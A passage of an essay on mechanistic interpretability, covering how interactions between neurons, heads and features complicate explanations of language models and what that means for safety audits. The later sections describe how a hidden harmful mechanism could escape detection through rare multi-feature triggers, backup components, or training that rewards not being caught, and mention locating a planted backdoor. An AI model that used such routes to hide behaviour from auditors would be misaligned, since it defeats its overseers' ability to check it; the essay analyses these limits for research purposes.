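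In an essay, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with "small related offshoots" (quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*). About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The 70% and 1.7% figures come from different tools and standards, so the gap between them doesn't measure a change in the network. According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

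Neurons have an advantage as parts because ablating two neurons in the same MLP has exactly additive effects on that MLP's output. The output is a sum of one term per neuron, and each neuron applies its nonlinear function only to its own input. For example, two neurons that square their inputs could compute the product $xy$ by taking $x + y$ and $x - y$ as inputs, and those neurons wouldn't interact in the output even though $x$ and $y$ do. Rotating the neurons' inputs would generally lose this property.

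There is also evidence for using neurons as the parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs and used them to trace circuits. But other groupings sometimes work better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that principal components describe AlexNet, an early image classifier, more completely than neurons do. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds features from groups of neurons that are active together, and reports that these features steer language models better than SAE features. The same combinations of neurons recur across related features. Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks kept functions apart in subspaces, but no group of single neurons separated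 them.

Whether a neuron has one meaning is a separate question from whether its effects add to those of other neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a harmful plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both neurons could have clear labels, and the plan would still depend on their interaction. Similarly, the heads in the name circuit have some of the clearest roles described in a language model, yet L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 have an interaction of +0.63.

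Clean neurons would help in a more limited way. If each neuron has one job, a researcher can describe an interaction between two of them in terms of two concepts, whereas an interaction between two mixed neurons could involve any of their jobs. Finding the interactions would still take joint ablations, because the normalisation, attention and MLPs of later layers combine the outputs of neurons in earlier ones. Ma and colleagues' experiment could be repeated on clean neurons by removing random subsets of the most active ones and comparing the share of interaction with that of SAE features and rotations at the same layer.

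## Whether interpretability needs additive explanations

A better choice of parts can shrink the interactions in a language model, but no choice so far has removed them. A sceptic could conclude that explaining a network by its parts doesn't work. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a system by its parts is to say what each part contributes.
2. A part has a definite contribution only if its effect does not depend on the other parts.
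3. In trained networks, the effects of parts do depend on the other parts.
4. So explaining trained networks by their parts fails.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but researchers disagree about each of them.

### Composition instead of contributions

Shah and colleagues come close to accepting the first premise, that explaining means stating contributions. They ask how a model's components combine to produce its output, and note that the network's computation graph, the full list of its operations, is a trivial answer. It is correct but doesn't help anyone understand the model. They therefore look for a simpler function, and choose one that gives each component a score, which they read as its additive contribution.

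Programmers explain their work without such scores. Suppose one function in a shop's software takes 10% off an order and the next adds 20% tax, so an order of 200 comes to 216. It would come to 240 without the discount, 180 without the tax and 200 without either. The discount changes the price by −24 with the tax and by −20 without it, so with the price as the measure of performance, the two functions have an interaction of +4. The program is still easy to explain, because the descriptions "take off 10%" and "add 20%", plus the fact that one function feeds the other, predict all four prices.

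In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) build a theory around this kind of explanation. They start from the principle of compositionality, usually credited to Gottlob Frege, that the meaning of a whole derives from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. They treat a model as a wiring diagram with a function for each box. An explanation gives each box a description that a person can understand. The explanation is faithful if someone could rebuild each box's function from its description with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, which excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". Among faithful explanations, they prefer the shortest. None of these conditions requires effects to be additive.

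If every description is exact, the rebuilt boxes reproduce the whole network, including its interactions. Small errors can grow, however. Suppose ten boxes run in sequence, each description has an error of $\varepsilon$, and each box can at most double a difference in its input. The error at the end can then reach

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512) = 1{,}023\,\varepsilon .$$

A description's accuracy also depends on the inputs a researcher tests. For example, "this head does almost nothing" describes a backup head fairly well until the name movers are removed. Gauderis and colleagues let the researcher choose whether to measure the error on natural data or on the inputs that interventions produce.

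A compositional explanation also has to describe how the components connect. In GPT-2 small, an attention head can read the output of any head in an earlier layer, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads. Each pair has three possible connections, because the earlier head can affect the later one's query, key or value. The explanation can be short only if most of these 28,512 connections either don't matter or follow a pattern. Gauderis and colleagues accept that a person can know every low-level component of a network and still not understand its behaviour. They propose redrawing the network's diagram with simpler boxes that compute the same thing, but a given network may not have a short diagram.

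The first premise is therefore false as a general claim about explanation. Giving it up makes explanation harder, because the researcher then needs short descriptions of the connections as well as the parts.

### Contributions in context

The second premise, that a definite contribution can't depend on the other parts, conflicts with ordinary practice in epidemiology. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite research on infection with *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Alcohol's effect depends on age, but it is definite within each age group. Similarly, ablating the negative name mover L10H7 in GPT-2 small helps the model when the name movers are in place and harms it when they are not.

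A component's effect can depend on context and still be explained, as long as it follows a regular rule. A defender of the premise could rightly object that listing the effect in every context would explain nothing. Each head in GPT-2 small has 143 others around it, and each of those may be present or ablated, which makes about 1.1 × 10⁴³ contexts. But a rule can replace the list. The discount function has a different effect on every order, and "10% of the order" covers them all. Copy suppression would be such a rule for L10H7: the head would lower a word's score to the extent that earlier components already predict it.

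Another, more technical defence draws on a 2005 paper by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which described a situation in which standard experiments can't isolate the effect along one causal path because a variable on that path also affects the outcome by another route. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream puts every component of a transformer in this situation. But a researcher can patch values from one run of a network into another and measure both the noising and the denoising effect, whereas an epidemiologist can't observe the same person both drinking and abstaining. Both effects are contributions of the component, so a researcher who reports only one should say which it is.

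Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description of a component would have to account for its interactions, but say that only a search over combinations of components could guarantee such a description, and that this search is infeasible for the models people care about. They recommend measuring the interaction and reporting it as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it. A large value suggests that the conclusion about a component depends on the prompts, or that a ranking of single components will miss part of the mechanism.

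Their advice depends on components having distinct functions. They could interpret the interactions in the name circuit because its heads fall into groups with distinct functions, which Wang and colleagues had established separately. When a function is spread over many components, each interaction mixes several relationships and is hard to interpret. A component's contribution in a given context is still well defined in that case, but it may not be informative.

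### How much the parts depend on one another

The evidence from GPT-2 small supports the third premise, that effects depend on the other parts. MacLeod and colleagues warn, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!" They treat leaving out a term as a testable hypothesis that the function is still a good approximation without it.

The hypothesis that components do not interact sometimes passes a test. Vig and colleagues assumed it in a 2020 study of gender bias, where the prompts in each pair differed by a single pronoun, and noising and denoising did give nearly equal effects. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a gender bias test on GPT-2 small, the two methods ranked its heads rather differently. This may be because many heads have effects near zero, so small differences can reorder them.

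The main evidence against the premise comes from COAR, Shah and colleagues' regression method, whose scores accurately predicted the effects of new ablations "despite this evident misspecification". But random ablations of a few components seldom remove both members of a backup pair, so the result is compatible with strong interactions. It shows that a network whose parts depend on one another can still have a useful additive summary, at least for ablations of this kind.

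The sceptic's argument holds only if the parts depend on each other so strongly and irregularly that no short description covers the dependence. Measurements on one circuit can't establish that for networks in general. Researchers who think single scores are not enough disagree about what should replace them.

### Interactions as the units of explanation

Quanshi Zhang's group treats interactions as the units of explanation. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, rewrite a network's output on one prompt as a sum of AND terms and OR terms. An AND term adds a fixed amount if every word in some set is visible, and an OR term adds a fixed amount if at least one is. This explanation is still additive and fits the premise that explaining means stating contributions, but it assigns those contributions to patterns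 of words rather than to single words or heads.

A full set of such terms fits any network, so a good fit is evidence only if it takes few terms. With ten words in a prompt, the 100 strongest terms reproduced almost exactly the outputs for all 1,024 ways of masking those words (R² = 0.997).

Single scores also leave out the order of each interaction, which allows a reasonable guess about whether the interaction will hold on new data. Zhang and colleagues trained one image classifier on each half of a dataset and checked which terms both had learned. The two networks shared more than 70% of the effect of single-patch terms, compared with 33% for six-patch terms. Higher-order terms also grew stronger when the network began to overfit.

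Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network does, and that their explanation is not fully equivalent to the network's true function. They also hold that the whole network encodes these terms, so no particular neuron or circuit is responsible for any one term. An engineer can therefore use the terms to see how an output depends on ten words that a researcher picked, but not to decide which attention head to change.

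### Whether there is one right set of parts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than two dozen researchers, describes the field's aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor from Plato. The researchers think that heads, neurons and layers are not the right parts to divide a network into, and that the methods for finding better parts lack a sound theory. Someone who holds this view can accept every measured interaction and still reject the sceptic's conclusion, because strong interactions may only mean that the network has been divided into the wrong parts.

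Williams and colleagues question whether such natural boundaries exist. They compare networks with living things, which biologists study at the levels of organisms, organs, cells and molecules. Each level has real mechanisms, and a simple step at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it up in different ways, each suited to a different aim.

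When researchers train sparse autoencoders with different settings, a feature in one often appears as several narrower features in another, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the resulting sets of features. If there is one true set, this is a defect, but a pluralist would expect it and choose the set that best suits the purpose, such as controlling outputs, understanding how a model generalises or detecting deception.

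Pluralism fits the mathematics of interactions well. The product $xy$ has an interaction between $x$ and $y$ but none between $x+y$ and $x-y$, and both descriptions are correct. Some divisions still seem better than others across many tasks, since sparse-autoencoder features interacted less than random rotations in every setting that Ma and colleagues tried. Agreement between unrelated methods would be better evidence that networks have natural divisions. So far, neurons, sparse-autoencoder features and subcomponents of the weights give quite different divisions.

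Gauderis and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that the quality of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities, but once the acceptable error and the data are fixed, they compare all explanations by length alone.

### Whether complex systems resist explanation by parts

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott doubt that finding better parts would help interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, they describe language models, the weather and the brain as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak nonlinear connections. They point out that meteorologists don't track molecules and psychologists don't add up the contributions of neurons.

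Their main argument is that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can only grasp an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short summary leaves out edge cases, which are often where the risks are. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers worked for months to find the nodes behind one task. Those nodes performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

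*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a related argument from computational irreducibility, the idea that the most efficient way to predict the behaviour of some systems is to run them. The essay presents coarse-grained models of an AI system as more promising than detailed ones.

Some of this disagreement is about the level of description. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. A direction in a layer's activations is also a component, though a coarser one, and the refusal directions that Erramilli tested in Qwen-2.5-7B had nearly additive effects. Williams and colleagues reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the charge of reductionism doesn't apply, because a mechanistic explanation need not treat the lowest level as the most important.

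Hendrycks and Hiscott also observe that models often keep their overall behaviour when they lose entire layers, and infer that we learn little by studying components in isolation. But the same thing would happen if other components compensated for the lost layers. The observation is therefore a much better reason to ablate components together than to stop studying them.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists are not discouraged. This argument shows that experiments on networks are easy to run, but not that the resulting explanations will be short. A commenter with a background in neuroscience similarly argued, in the discussion of Neel Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably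 find deceptive AI*, that easy experiments and full access to a network's internals are real advantages over brain research but don't solve the fundamental problems that the two fields share.

Another option is to train networks that are easier to divide, as Leo Gao of OpenAI describes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao's team trained new models with sparse connections and explained behaviours about as complex as indirect object identification with roughly half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small has 26 heads of 64 channels each. These results show that a network can have a short explanation, but not that existing networks do. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

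None of these replies deals with the edge cases. Whether the loss of edge cases matters depends on what someone wants the explanation for.

### What each use of an explanation requires

Predicting the effect of one intervention requires the least from an explanation. A researcher who can run the intervention can measure its effect, including all interactions, in a single run without any explanation. Explanations become useful when there are too many interventions to run. An additive explanation is then adequate if the new interventions resemble those used to compute its scores, and researchers can check its adequacy by testing it on held-out interventions.

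Editing a behaviour is harder because the engineer has to choose among many possible changes. Shah and colleagues state an objective, such as making a classifier forget one class, and use COAR's scores to search for a set of components whose ablation should achieve it. They applied the method to five tasks, including correcting errors and locating a planted backdoor, and it needed no further training.

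The scores only have to be good enough to suggest an edit, because the engineer can then test the edited model. If a backup component takes over the behaviour, the test will show that the edit failed. But because of unmeasured interactions, the edit may harm an ability that nobody thought to check, or the old behaviour may return on prompts unlike those in the test.

Ruling out a hidden harmful mechanism is a much stronger claim than finding one, because it covers every set of components and every situation the model might encounter. A researcher can show that such a mechanism exists by measuring only the interactions that belong to it, but ruling one out requires assuming that all unmeasured interactions are harmless.

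Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs only when several particular features are active together. Each is active on 1% of prompts, independently of the others, and the model has 10,000 features.

| Features that must be active together | Prompts per million where they are | Possible sets of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 million |
| 3 | 1 | 167 billion |
| 4 | 0.01 | 416 trillion |

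If the behaviour needs four features, a million ordinary prompts have about a 1% chance of triggering it. On prompts that don't trigger it, ablating any combination of the four features doesn't change the behaviour. Even if a researcher measured every interaction of every order on those prompts, the terms linking these features to the behaviour would all be zero. The researcher could activate the features artificially, but testing every set of four would take about 13,000 years at a thousand runs per second.

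A real mechanism would probably leave more traces. Its features might have small effects of their own, or occur together more often than expected by chance, so a search that builds up from small sets to larger ones could find them. Any guarantee would have to assume that hidden mechanisms leave such traces, which is doubtful if training has rewarded a model for not being caught. MacLeod and colleagues' proposal to look for new interactions among components has the same limitation. An unfamiliar interaction would be a reason to investigate, but finding none on the inputs tested so far would be much weaker evidence of safety.

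Backups can also hide a mechanism. If two groups of components can each produce the harmful behaviour, ablating only one leaves the behaviour in place, so a researcher who tests one group at a time would wrongly conclude that neither produces it.

Using Vaidyanathan and colleagues' curvature bound, researchers could in principle rule out large interactions between a component and everything that bypasses it, without testing each set of components. They would have to prove that the bound is tiny for every component on every relevant input. But finding the greatest curvature of a large network over all those inputs is itself a search for rare exceptions.

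One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle, but estimated that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of the small part of a model that it covers. A further reply suggested that combining many pieces that each make sense individually could produce something unexpected. Leaving out the unexplained parts removes their interactions with everything else, but the explained parts still interact with one another.

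Questions about a single behaviour face the same difficulty. In the discussion of Gao's essay, a commenter argued that a perfect answer to any question about a model must include an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. The commenter once hoped looser arguments would be enough, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make even these hard in practice. Gao is much more optimistic, but says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations that researchers can devise.

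*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports a clear gap between explaining a model's mechanisms and reliably controlling the model or guaranteeing its safety. Researchers who identify a computation behind a behaviour often can't tell whether it is sufficient on its own or works together with other mechanisms. Most methods also trace the circuit for a single output token, but harmful behaviour might unfold over many.

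Potts is optimistic about interpretability in the long run but concedes that it has no success story in AI safety yet. To judge the risk of deploying a model, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave, with analysis of its activations in support. Such tests can miss rare combinations too, since a prompt triggers the behaviour only if it activates all four features together. An incomplete explanation could still improve the tests by suggesting where to look. A researcher who found a component that responds only to four features at once could activate all four and see what the model does.
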